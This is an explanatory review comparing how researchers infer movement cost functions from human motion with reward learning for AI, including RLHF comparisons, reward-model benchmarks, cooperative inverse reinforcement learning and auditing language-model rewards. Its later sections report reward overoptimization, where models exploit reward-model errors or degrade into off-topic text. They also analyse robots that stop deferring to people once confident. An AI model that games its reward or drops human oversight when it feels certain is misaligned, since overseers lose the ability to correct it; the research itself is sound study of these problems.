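Applying one man's cost function to the other man tests it out of sample. For the unaffected legs, the other man's cost function worked almost as well as the leg's own, adding only 6 and 11 N of error, even though the two sets of weights look quite different. One reason may be that both penalize activation, and peak and average activation are similar enough to substitute for each other.

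Cost functions transferred poorly between the affected legs. The younger man's cost function gave an error of 283 N on the older man's affected leg, ranking 15th of the 17 compared there (15 single candidates and two inferred mixtures). The older man's gave an error of 257 N on the younger man's affected leg, which ranked third but was far above the 165 N from the cost function inferred from that leg. In three of the four legs, the best single candidate had a lower error than the mixture inferred from the other man. This comparison slightly favors the single candidates, because the best one is known only after trying all 15 on that leg.

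Two men are too few to explain the pattern. They differed in age, recovery and spasticity, and there was no healthy comparison group, so the failure might be due to the stroke, to ordinary differences between people or to errors in the estimated forces. The study shows that a cost function can fit one person's leg well and transfer badly to another's, but it can't show how often that happens.

The older man's affected leg also shows why a large weight on an objective is poor evidence that a person minimizes it. Power received more than half the weight for that leg, but power alone predicted the leg's forces with an error of 303 N, tied for the worst of the 15 candidates. Combining power with activation reduced the error to 213 N. Two poor models can have errors that offset each other, as with energy and smoothness in the bar experiment.

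### New trials and a new person reaching for a bar

In their 2025 reaching study, Mehrdad and colleagues used two people's recordings from the bar experiment. They took one person's 20 reaches from each of five postures, fitted the weights of seven candidate costs to 10 of them chosen at random, and predicted the other 10. They then used the same weights to predict the second person's 20 reaches from each posture. In one version the weights stayed fixed during the reach. In the others, the reach was divided into six or eight equal sections, and the weights could change from one section to the next.

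| Weights during the reach | Error on the fitted trials | Error on new trials | Error on the new person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 10.4° | 10.9° | 11.5° |
| Six sections | 6.4° | 7.7° | 7.9° |
| Eight sections | 5.6° | 7.0° | 8.2° |

Letting the weights vary improved the predictions as well as the fit, so the extra flexibility captured something the two people shared. But it also began to fit peculiarities of the first person. The eight-section version has 56 weights per posture, and its error was almost 50% higher on the second person than on the fitted trials. It predicted the second person slightly worse than the six-section version did, although it had fitted the training data better.

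Errors differed widely between starting postures, which the averages do not show. From the fourth posture, the eight-section errors were 3.8°, 2.8° and 4.3° across the three columns. From the third, where the elbow starts sharply bent, they were 7.3°, 13.6° and 13.0°. The error from this third posture nearly doubled on new reaches by the same person and rose no further on a different person. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in the posture rather than in the change of person.

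Mehrdad and colleagues call the transfer promising but warn that they tested it on only one new person. The transfer was also easy, because each posture had its own weights and the second person started from the same five postures. A demanding baseline would replay the first person's average joint angles from each posture. If that predicted the second person equally well, the study would have shown only that the two people move alike, which doesn't require them to share a cost function.

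### One cost for everyone

In a 2026 study, the same group asked whether a single cost function could cover all 15 people and all five postures. Mehrdad and colleagues inferred cost functions at three levels of generality, with weights that varied during the reach at every level. The errors of these cost functions, averaged over the five postures, were as follows:

| What each cost had to cover | Number of costs | Recorded reaches used for each | Mean error |
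|---|---|---|---|
| One person, one posture | 75 | 3 | 9.7° |
| One person, all postures | 15 | 5 | 12.5° |
| All people, all postures | 1 | 75 | 12.5° |

Requiring one cost function to work for every posture added almost 3° of error, and requiring it to work for every person as well added practically none. If these averages are right, people differ less from one another in this task than any one of them differs between postures. This is evidence that all 15 people have something in common, but it could be the shape of the human arm just as easily as a shared objective.

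The study's title refers to "global intent", and the researchers say that the universal cost predicts human reaching. Each person contributed only five reaches to the fit, so most of the 1,500 recorded reaches played no part in it. But every person and posture was represented in the fit, so the study tested prediction only on new trials. The researchers could test it on new people by inferring the cost from 14 participants and predicting the reaches of the 15th, and on new postures by leaving out one of the five in the same way. Both tests need only the existing recordings. The posture test would be particularly informative because the single cost predicted reaches from some postures less accurately than others, with an error of 7.8° from the first posture and 18.0° from the third.

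Robotics researchers have a practical reason to test predictions, since a robot that mispredicts a person's movement may hit them. *A Hybrid Framework for Understanding and Predicting Human Reaching Motions* infers composite costs for reaching in three dimensions and uses the resulting models to explain and predict reaching. The shared-table experiment by Mainprice and colleagues included baseline methods, which makes its results more convincing than a low error alone would be. But it involved only one pair of people, so it provides little evidence about how well the method predicts the movements of others.

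### Finger forces on other days and under other loads

Grasping offers some of the best positive evidence, perhaps because finger forces nearly meet the conditions for identifying a cost. When Terekhov, Zatsiorsky and their colleagues proved their uniqueness theorem, they also estimated a cost from people holding an object. They report that this cost could predict how the fingers shared the force across a vast range of external forces and torques. One short formula therefore covered many loads, whereas a stored habit would need a separate entry for each.

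This was a harder test if the inferred objective had to predict movement under loads that weren't used to estimate it. Researchers who use this method generally predict performance in the same task conditions they used for estimation, so it is safest to read the result as a compact description of movement under a wide range of loads.

A later grasping experiment tested the same method over time. Participants repeated the task on three days, and the researchers used the cost function inferred from each day to predict the forces recorded on the other days. These predictions were more accurate than those from other commonly used cost functions, so the inferred functions were probably not just fitting one day's noise. But the comparison favored them if the others were standard formulas not fitted to the individual. Testing each participant's cost function against one inferred from another participant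 would show how much of the accuracy was specific to the individual.

Tests under changed dynamics remain the rarest kind in this literature. The clearest human example is the virtual cliff experiment by Berniker and colleagues, which gave a mixed result. Berret and colleagues compared a fixed mixture of energy and smoothness with single cost functions in the bar experiment, but they tested the mixture under changed dynamics only in a small trial with two people reaching horizontally.

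### When the weights change with the conditions

Researchers often infer new weights in the new condition instead of using the old ones to predict how people will move. If the weights differ, the researchers may conclude that people changed their priorities. But the inferred weights can also change when preferences stay the same, either because the cost function has the wrong form or because the model of the body is wrong, as with the wrong arm mass when the person picked up a load.

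Suppose a person earns p points for each newton of force F they apply, and they dislike the effort as much as losing F³ points. Their best force is √(p/3), so they press with 1 newton when p is 3 and 2 newtons when p is 12. An analyst who assumes the effort is as bad as losing wF² points will infer w = p/(2F), which is 1.5 in the first condition and 3 in the second. The person seems to have become twice as averse to effort, though only the reward per newton has changed.

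Both explanations fit these two conditions exactly, but they can predict different forces in a third. At p = 27, the unchanged cubic cost predicts a force of 3 newtons. To make a prediction from changed preferences, the analyst must first say how aversion to effort depends on pay. If aversion rises linearly with pay, w will be 5.5 and the force about 2.5 newtons. An analyst who waits for the result and then reports a new w has made no prediction. To support a claim that preferences changed, the analyst therefore has to fix a rule for the change in advance and show that it predicts a further condition better than a constant cost of a different form does.

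In *Learning Personalised Human Sit-to-Stand Motion Strategies via Inverse Musculoskeletal Optimal Control*, Gordon, Christou and colleagues had four people repeatedly stand up from a bench fixed to a treadmill. In one set of trials, the belt never moved. In another, there was a 50% chance that it would jerk and make their feet slip. The team compared the first set with the trials in the second where the belt stayed still, so the physical conditions were the same and only the person's expectations differed. All four moved measurably differently when a slip was possible.

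The team then inferred weights on six candidate costs: effort, stability and the load on each of four joints. They report the weights for three people, with five movements per condition. The overall change below is the straight-line distance between a person's two lists of weights.

| Person | Stability weight, no slips | Stability weight, slips possible | Overall change in weights | Fitting error, before and after |
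|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.178, 0.221 |
| 2 | 0.045 | 0.367 | 0.50 | 0.134, 0.260 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.209 | 0.39 | 0.235, 0.194 |

Two of the three seem to care more about stability when they might slip, as one might expect. But some of these changes may be errors in the method's estimates. Gordon and colleagues also tested the method on eight simulated movements with known weights and no measurement noise, and the recovered weights were off by 0.123 on average and by 0.372 in the worst case. The first person's change of 0.26 is smaller than that worst error, and the third's is barely larger. Errors could be larger in real recordings, which are noisier, and each change compares two estimates that may both be wrong.

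The second person's weights changed more, but their fitting error also rose more, almost doubling. When a model fits much worse in the new condition, its new weights are weaker evidence about the person. Gordon and colleagues conclude that their six candidates don't fully cover the recorded movements.

Even if the inferred change in the stability weight is accurate, the person's preferences may not have changed. Someone who values staying upright as much as before will still move more cautiously if they think the floor may slip. The inference left out this belief, so the weights had to account for its effects. To check this, one could keep the original weights, add a 50% chance of a slip to the forward problem, and compute the best way to stand up. If that predicts the cautious movement, a change in preferences isn't needed to explain it. Gordon and colleagues plan to measure how well their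 models predict movement in future work with exoskeletons.

Bodily changes create the same ambiguity. The method used for finger forces has produced different cost functions for tired people, older people and people with Parkinson's disease. Fatigue, age and the disease might each change what the nervous system minimizes, but they also change what the muscles and nerves can do. In the stroke study, power was the only candidate that explicitly included how fast a muscle changes length, which also triggers a spastic muscle to tighten. Bečanović and colleagues suggest that the weight on power may represent how the nervous system controls a spastic leg, but acknowledge that it may also reflect the body's structure and the demands of the task. Researchers could test this by adding the spastic reflex to the body model and inferring the weights again. If the weight on power fell sharply, the original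 weight probably reflected the reflex.

Researchers can also check a shift in the weights by returning people to the original condition. If the old weights don't come back, practice, fatigue or noise may have caused the shift. If they do, the shift is repeatable, but a wrong model could also produce the same shift every time.

### Testing a learned reward by optimizing it

Machine learning has a problem similar to the failure to recompute a movement. In preference-based reward learning, an agent and a reward model often train together. The agent tries something, the reward model learns from comparisons of the results, and the agent adjusts to the updated reward. If the agent ends up performing well, that doesn't show that the final reward is good. The agent reached its behavior by following a series of earlier rewards, and the final one may be accurate only near that behavior.

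In *On the Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, Lev McKinney and colleagues (2023) trained new agents from scratch on reward functions that had already been learned. In both small environments and simulated control tasks, these rewards could fail to teach the new agents the intended behavior. How badly they failed depended on the design of the reward model and on which behaviors were in its training data. A beginner makes mistakes that an experienced agent no longer makes, so a reward model trained mostly on competent behavior may score those mistakes arbitrarily.

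Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found a related problem in language models in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). Reward models that performed similarly on familiar data gave very different rewards once a language model had been optimized against one of them. Improving the score from one reward model didn't necessarily improve the score from another trained on the same data. Combining several reward models helped, especially when their base models were pretrained separately, but didn't eliminate the problem because all of them shared some errors.

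Ordinary accuracy can miss this. Suppose a reward model is right about 99% of answers but gives an undeserved top score to the other 1%. A system that generates one answer has a 1% chance of producing an overrated one. If it generates 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance of keeping an overrated answer is about 15%, and with 256 answers it is 92%. The same reward model would be about 99% accurate on a test of randomly chosen answers.

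Those two studies predate today's reward models, but evaluation still has the same gap. Developers usually compare reward models on benchmarks that measure how often the model gives the better answer a higher score. This is like a test on new trials, or on new tasks if the questions are different enough. Sunghwan Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, report that scores on existing benchmarks correlated only weakly with how well language models performed after training on the rewards. They recommend comparing many good and bad answers from a variety of models, and choosing pairs that differ as little as possible except in correctness.

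Saumya Malik and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about their own benchmark, *RewardBench 2*. It uses new questions written by people, because benchmarks often reuse questions that developers also use to evaluate finished language models. Reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the first version. Their scores correlated strongly with their performance in actual use, both for picking the best of several answers and for reinforcement learning. This makes the benchmark a more credible substitute for testing reward models in use than one nobody has checked, although a correlation across many reward models doesn't guarantee that any particular one will stay accurate under optimization.

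Other tests check for specific biases, as in Christian and colleagues' 2026 comparison of reward models built on Llama and Gemma. Such a test can reveal a problem that does not show up in average accuracy, and it takes much less compute than training a new language model on each reward. To find out how much the bias would change a language model's behavior, researchers still have to optimize the reward and examine the result.

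## How far the comparison between movement costs and human values holds

Inferring a movement cost should be easier than inferring someone's values. Researchers can estimate the mass of an arm, record its joint angles, and have a person repeat a one-second reach 20 times. They rarely consider more than one or two dozen candidate costs. A person's values show over years, in situations that never repeat exactly, and nobody could list everything a person cares about. Different analyses of the same few reaches in the bar experiment disagree about what people minimize, so we should expect more trouble inferring values.

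This argument from the easier case works only for difficulties that the two problems share, so it fails when a difficulty is specific to movement or when people who infer values have evidence that movement researchers lack.

Measurement noise is largely peculiar to movement. Tiny errors in joint angles become huge errors in acceleration, but nobody has to compute an acceleration to see which of two jobs a person took. Movement costs are also unusually alike, since jerk, joint acceleration and torque change all penalize abrupt motion. Someone who turns down a higher salary to live near a sick parent separates money from family more sharply than most reaches separate jerk from torque change. (The choice still doesn't show whether they acted from love or duty, so the ambiguity returns at a finer level.)

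Other difficulties apply to values as well as movement. The reward of any agent that plans over time can contain shaping terms that its behavior doesn't reveal, and no method can give weight to a value missing from its list of candidates. Wrong assumptions about the person are probably a bigger problem for inferring values. A laboratory can weigh a load, but it can't easily establish what someone believed about a career when they chose it. It also can't rerun that choice under changed conditions, as it can with a reach in a few minutes.

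### A cost that nobody endorses

Suppose Berret and colleagues are right, and a participant learns that her nervous system penalizes rough joint motion. She has no reason to defend or regret the penalty. If such a penalty exists, it is a fact about her nervous system, and an observer who identifies it has nothing more to infer about it.

Finding what drives a person's behavior may not be enough to find their values. Someone who checks their phone at every meal may wish they didn't, and a machine that correctly inferred the cause of the habit and then catered to it would be working against them. Inferring values also means finding out what the person would endorse on reflection, and movement studies give researchers no practice in that.

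But the person can say that they dislike the habit, whereas nobody can report the weight they put on jerk. Statements about values need interpretation like any other behavior, as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies, but when a statement conflicts with a habit, the observer at least has a reason not to rely on the habit alone. People also compare their values and revise them. If an argument changes a person's mind, a method that fits one fixed reward will treat the change as noise, or average the old view with the new one.

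### Choosing between efforts

Movement scientists can also ask people what they prefer. In *A Neuroeconomics Approach to Inferring Utility Functions in Sensorimotor Control*, Körding, Fukunaga and colleagues (2004) had five people hold a robot's handle and feel two pulses of force that differed in strength and duration. Each person chose the pulse that took less effort and then felt it again. The team adjusted one pulse until the person chose both equally often, which gave pairs that took that person equal effort. Plotting these pulses by strength and duration and joining the points of equal effort gave indifference curves, which economists use to show combinations of goods that a buyer values equally.

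Such choices show only the order of the costs. If costs of 1, 2 and 3 explain them, so do costs of 1, 4 and 9. To put numbers on the curves, the team had people compare one pulse with a smaller pulse felt twice in quick succession, and assumed that two identical pulses have twice the cost of one. Given this assumption, the cost rose roughly in proportion to force times duration, all raised to the power 1.1. The assumption is natural, but the second pulse might have a higher cost because the arm is tired, or a lower one because the person is ready for it.

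Surprisingly, people preferred a two-second pulse to a one-second pulse of the same strength. Körding and colleagues think this is because the longer pulses also built up more slowly, which made them easier to resist. No simple function of force and duration fitted the curves, although their shape was similar in all five people. The team suggests that researchers who start from a hypothetical cost, as most movement studies do, are likely to miss such effects.

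Morel, Ulbrich and Gail (2017), in *What makes a reach movement effortful?*, extended the approach to reaching. People tried two reaches against resistance, then had to repeat whichever felt less effortful. The team kept the total time per trial constant, so nobody could finish sooner by choosing quick reaches. Among the 17 people in one experiment, distance made no significant difference, and a 12 cm reach felt about as effortful as a 20 cm reach of the same duration against the same force. Reaches that lasted longer felt more effortful. A reach of 1.3 to 2 seconds against 5 newtons felt about as effortful as one of under 0.8 seconds against 9 newtons.

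Another 16 people chose between one reach and two easier ones. If effort rises in proportion to force, two reaches against 9 newtons should take as much effort as one against 18. If it rises with the square of force, they should take as much as one against about 12.7 newtons (9 × √2). The paper gives detailed results for two participants, who treated the two easier reaches as equal to one against 12 and 14 newtons respectively. Across the group, the best estimate of the exponent relating effort to force was 2, with a 95% interval from 1.56 to 2.48. Morel and colleagues attribute the difference between this exponent and the earlier estimate of 1.1 mainly to duration, which they held constant while the earlier team varied it together with force.

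Whether people choose by the same cost that governs their movements is still unclear. Squared force added up over time resembles a standard effort cost in models of motor control, and Morel and colleagues conclude that choice and motor control follow "partly overlapping optimization principles". However, they compared people's choices with formulas from the literature, and didn't infer a cost from how the same people move freely. In the bar experiment, by contrast, mechanical energy, which grows with distance for a given force, was a main part of the inferred cost, while the squared motor command contributed little. These results don't agree, but the tasks differ too much for them to contradict each other, since Morel's participants worked mainly against a machine and Berret's against gravity and the inertia of their own arms.

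Other studies of chosen effort disagree about energy too. *Using metabolic energy to quantify the subjective value of physical effort* reports that people choosing between reaches valued effort, on average, at its metabolic cost, with as many overvaluing it as undervaluing it. *Perceived effort for motor control and decision-making* calls metabolic energy alone an unlikely criterion, partly because people move faster for larger rewards. According to *Asymmetric valuation of gains and losses in effort-based decision making*, people are keener to avoid extra effort than to reduce the effort they already make. If so, the cost of a reach depends on what the person was used to, and no function of the movement alone can represent it.

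*A Model of Reward- and Effort-Based Optimal Decision Making and Motor Control* (Rigoux and Guigon, 2012) describes full agreement between choice and movement, in which a single quantity, expected reward minus effort, determines both which action a person chooses and how they carry it out. A direct test would infer a cost from someone's free reaches and use it to predict which of two new reaches they choose. If their choices didn't match the prediction even for effort, where people have just felt both options and have little reason to lie, we should expect larger gaps elsewhere between what people do and what they say they value.

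### What comparisons reveal that demonstrations hide

Developers of language models rely heavily on comparisons. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback and related preference methods as the dominant strategies for aligning language models with human values. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) likewise describes pairwise comparisons as central. In the standard procedure, developers fit a reward model to people's comparisons and use it to train the language model. Comparisons can also be based on written principles. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a language model makes some of the comparisons by consulting a list of principles.

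Comparisons can distinguish some rewards that demonstrations can't. In the earlier example of two equally likely rooms, behavior was consistent with both a reward of 4 in each room and a reward of 8 in one and 0 in the other. But a person asked to compare a run ending in one room with a run ending in the other will be indifferent if both rooms are worth 4, and will almost always choose the room worth 8 if the other is worth 0.

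Skalse and colleagues prove a strong version of this. If an observer has unlimited comparisons between all possible fragments of behavior, down to single steps, and knows exactly how the judge makes errors, then the comparisons determine the reward of every possible step. They also remove the ambiguity about shaping terms that remains when the judge sees only complete runs.

For a language model, a complete run is usually one answer to one prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that adding the same number to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change how those answers compare. A developer could add 100 to the reward of every answer to a medical question and subtract 100 from the reward of every answer to a request for a poem. The best answer to each prompt would stay the same, but the raw scores would mislead anyone who used them to decide which prompts the model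 handles well.

The difference between two answers' rewards is inferred from how often the judge mistakenly picks the worse one. Under the standard model of noisy choice, an answer that wins 73% of the time has a reward 1 higher than its rival, and one that wins 88% of the time has a reward 2 higher. A judge who never made mistakes would always choose the better answer, however small the difference, so the choices would reveal only the order of the rewards. The order isn't enough for choosing between uncertain outcomes, because whether a gamble between the best and worst outcomes is better than a certain middle one depends on how far apart the three rewards are.

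Körding and colleagues lacked the same information, so they assumed that doubling the pulse doubles its cost. Developers of reward models assume a formula for human error instead. Skalse and colleagues show that people's preferences between gambles would also supply the missing sizes, apart from scale and shaping. This works only if people weigh probabilities consistently, which is itself a strong assumption.

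### What comparisons still assume about the judge

Suppose one answer is better than another by 2 because it is more accurate, but half the time the judge can't tell and guesses. The better answer then wins 69% of comparisons instead of 88%, and fitting the standard model gives a difference of only 0.8. An improvement in tone that is worth 1 and easy to notice would still be estimated at 1. A system trained on these rewards would give up the accuracy for the tone, although the judge cares twice as much about the accuracy. The error in modeling the judge would look like a preference, as an error in the assumed arm mass does when inferring movement costs.

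Some sets of choices don't fit any reward. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that people's preferences can form a cycle when different qualities dominate different comparisons. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time, the best-fitting rewards are equal for all three, so the model predicts an even split for every pair even though the data show clear preferences.

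Judges also differ from one another. Suppose half the people in one group rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. In a second group, half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. Both groups split evenly on every pair, so pooled comparisons can't distinguish them, even though B is everyone's second choice in the first group and is ranked first by half the second group and last by the rest. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that pairwise comparisons can't identify such types of judge, and that rankings of at least three answers are needed.

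Even with a correct reward, developers have to decide how to use it. For example, a cautious system might always earn 3, while a bold one earns 10 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. The bold system has the higher average, 4, but under the standard noise model the cautious one would win about 57% of direct comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) shows that maximizing the chance of being preferred and maximizing the underlying reward can lead to different policies. Developers can't tell from comparisons alone which of these the judge would want.

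### Many kinds of evidence about one reward

One response to the limits of any single kind of data is to use several. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, propose that a robot can treat a demonstration, a comparison, a push on its arm, a spoken instruction or the press of an off switch as a choice the person makes because of the same reward. To interpret the choice, the robot needs a list of what else the person could have done, and a rule ψ that translates each option into robot behavior. The standard model of noisy choice then makes the probability of option c proportional to

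e^(β × reward of ψ(c))

where β is again the person's reliability. A person who presses the off switch could have done nothing, so the robot compares stopping where it is with carrying on. Suppose it thinks carrying on is equally likely to be 2 better or 2 worse than stopping. With β = 1, one press of the switch shifts the odds to about 7 to 1 that carrying on is worse.

The list of alternatives also helps the robot interpret language. "Do not go into the water" is consistent with standing still. But someone who wanted the robot to stand still would probably have said "Stand still", so the robot can infer that they want it to go around the water. If the robot has the wrong list, it will draw the wrong conclusion, as in the example of the shopper who hadn't noticed the cheaper peanuts.

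The framework also lets a robot work out which kind of feedback would be most informative. In the small environments that Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were best at the start, when the robot had little information about the reward, and comparisons were better later for refining its estimate. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources reduces ambiguity when each rules out reward functions that the other leaves possible. They add that in a fixed environment most sources leave similar ambiguities, which limits the gain.

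Jeon and colleagues combine signals by multiplying their probabilities, which assumes that the person's errors are independent. Three signals that each give odds of about 7 to 1 together give odds of about 400 to 1. But if a person shouts, pushes the arm away and hits the switch because they wrongly think the robot is about to hit the cat, all three signals come from the same false belief, and the robot still becomes nearly certain. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of people may infer a worse reward than a designer could have written by hand.

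### Keeping the machine uncertain

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2016) proposes another response, a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward but only the human knows what it is. The robot starts with a set of possible rewards and learns about the real one from what the human does. Because both players gain when the robot learns, the human has a reason to teach. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues solved larger versions of the game and found this teaching behavior in the solutions. Their method also relaxes the original assumption that the human is rational.

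A small calculation shows why uncertainty makes a robot willing to defer. Suppose an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Acting without asking is worth −2 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the robot proposes the action and the person, who knows which case is true, can veto it, the average value is 6. If the robot becomes 99% sure the action is good, acting is worth 9.7 and asking is worth 9.9, so the robot will stop asking if asking itself reduces the value by more than 0.2.

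A robot that defers because it is uncertain will therefore stop deferring once it becomes certain, whether or not it is right. This is a serious weakness when the true reward lies outside the set the robot considers, because uncertainty about which reward in the set is correct doesn't allow for the possibility that they are all wrong. Under the rules of probability, a reward that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the person does. An observer who watches the person standing at the window, but considers only pulls toward 0 and 10, will become increasingly certain of the weights 0.3 and 0.7.

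*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) examines this case. A robot that lacks some of the features a person cares about obeys less than it should, while one with extra, irrelevant features obeys more. This complicates the lesson from the simulated walker, where irrelevant candidates ruined the inferred weights, because a long list of features can make a robot safer even if it makes the robot worse at explaining a person's behavior. The paper also proposes a way to detect a missing feature. A robot that estimates the reward by maximum likelihood should nearly always obey a person's first order, so if it finds a reason to disobey one, it is probably missing a feature and should defer. As with the low-confidence signal that Bobu and colleagues used, the robot can detect that something is missing but can't identify what.

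### Inferring what a language model learned to pursue

Language models allow a check that is impossible with people, because the developers of a model can know the reward that trained it. A common training method rewards good answers and penalizes drifting away from the original model, with a weight β on the penalty (not the β that measures a person's reliability). If training reached the exact optimum, the reward R of an answer would satisfy

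R = β × ln(new probability / old probability) + a constant for each prompt

If a language model were trained to the optimum with a KL penalty of weight β for departing from the original model, an auditor could infer differences in reward by comparing the probabilities of answers before and after training. For the same prompt, an answer that became four times as likely would have a reward higher by β ln 2 than one that became twice as likely. This is an easier problem than inferring human values, because nobody has a version of a person from before they acquired their values. In practice, training stops short of the optimum, and an auditor may see only the text and not the probabilities.

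Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tested how much of the reward they could recover from text. They trained two small language models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. They then looked for a reward that scored non-toxic text above toxic text by a wide margin. The inferred rewards distinguished toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84% and 89% accuracy, slightly better than the toxicity classifier.

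That makes them good toxicity filters, but an exact copy of the training reward would have made the same mistakes as the original. In a simpler test with sentences of the form "the person is kind", a direct comparison of the inferred reward with the true one gave a rank correlation of 0.40, where 1 means the same order.

The reward also varied during fitting. The team saved 60 versions of it for the smaller model, and eight of them classified text about equally well but gave quite different scores. Some mainly penalized toxic sentences, while others mainly rewarded harmless ones. Joselowitz and colleagues regard this variety as a strength, because a developer can choose the version that suits the task. But it leaves an auditor unable to tell which reward the model was trained to pursue.

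They also used the inferred rewards to train the original models again, a test under optimization.

| Model | Before training | Trained on the true reward | Trained on the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| 410 million parameters | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% |

The percentages are estimated probabilities of toxic output. The result for the smaller model is encouraging. For the larger model, matching the true reward is weak evidence because the true reward made so little difference.

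Bou and colleagues inferred a distribution of possible rewards instead of a single one, and updated it in five rounds as they added data. They compared outputs from before and after training, in models of up to 8 billion parameters. When they trained a model with 1 billion parameters on the estimate from the first round, it learned to avoid toxic words by producing useless text that strayed off topic, repeated itself and broke off. With estimates from later rounds, the text stayed coherent and its toxicity fell about as much as with the true reward. This is good evidence that ambiguity in a reward has practical consequences and that more data can reduce that ambiguity.

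The method worked less well on helpfulness, a vaguer goal. The inferred reward correctly identified the more helpful answer 72.5% of the time for a model with 1 billion parameters and 72.9% for one with 8 billion, compared with 50% for guessing.

Every reward that Bou and colleagues consider is a weighted sum of fixed text features. With enough data, the distribution will narrow to the best of these even if the true reward isn't among them, so narrowing is a less reliable sign of closing in on the objective than they suggest. They also report that uncertainty rises with distance from the training examples, with a correlation of 0.989. This helps flag unfamiliar text, but a weighted sum behaves this way almost automatically, because larger feature values magnify any uncertainty in the weights.

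Both teams also knew what they were looking for. Joselowitz and colleagues advise anyone auditing an unfamiliar model to choose prompts that capture the property of interest, which amounts to listing candidates. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) suggests using cognitive models of human reasoning as a further benchmark for learned rewards, though these also rest on assumptions about the mind. In a harder, blind test, one team would train a model on a secret mixture of objectives, including one that no standard list contains, and another would try to infer the mixture from the model's outputs.
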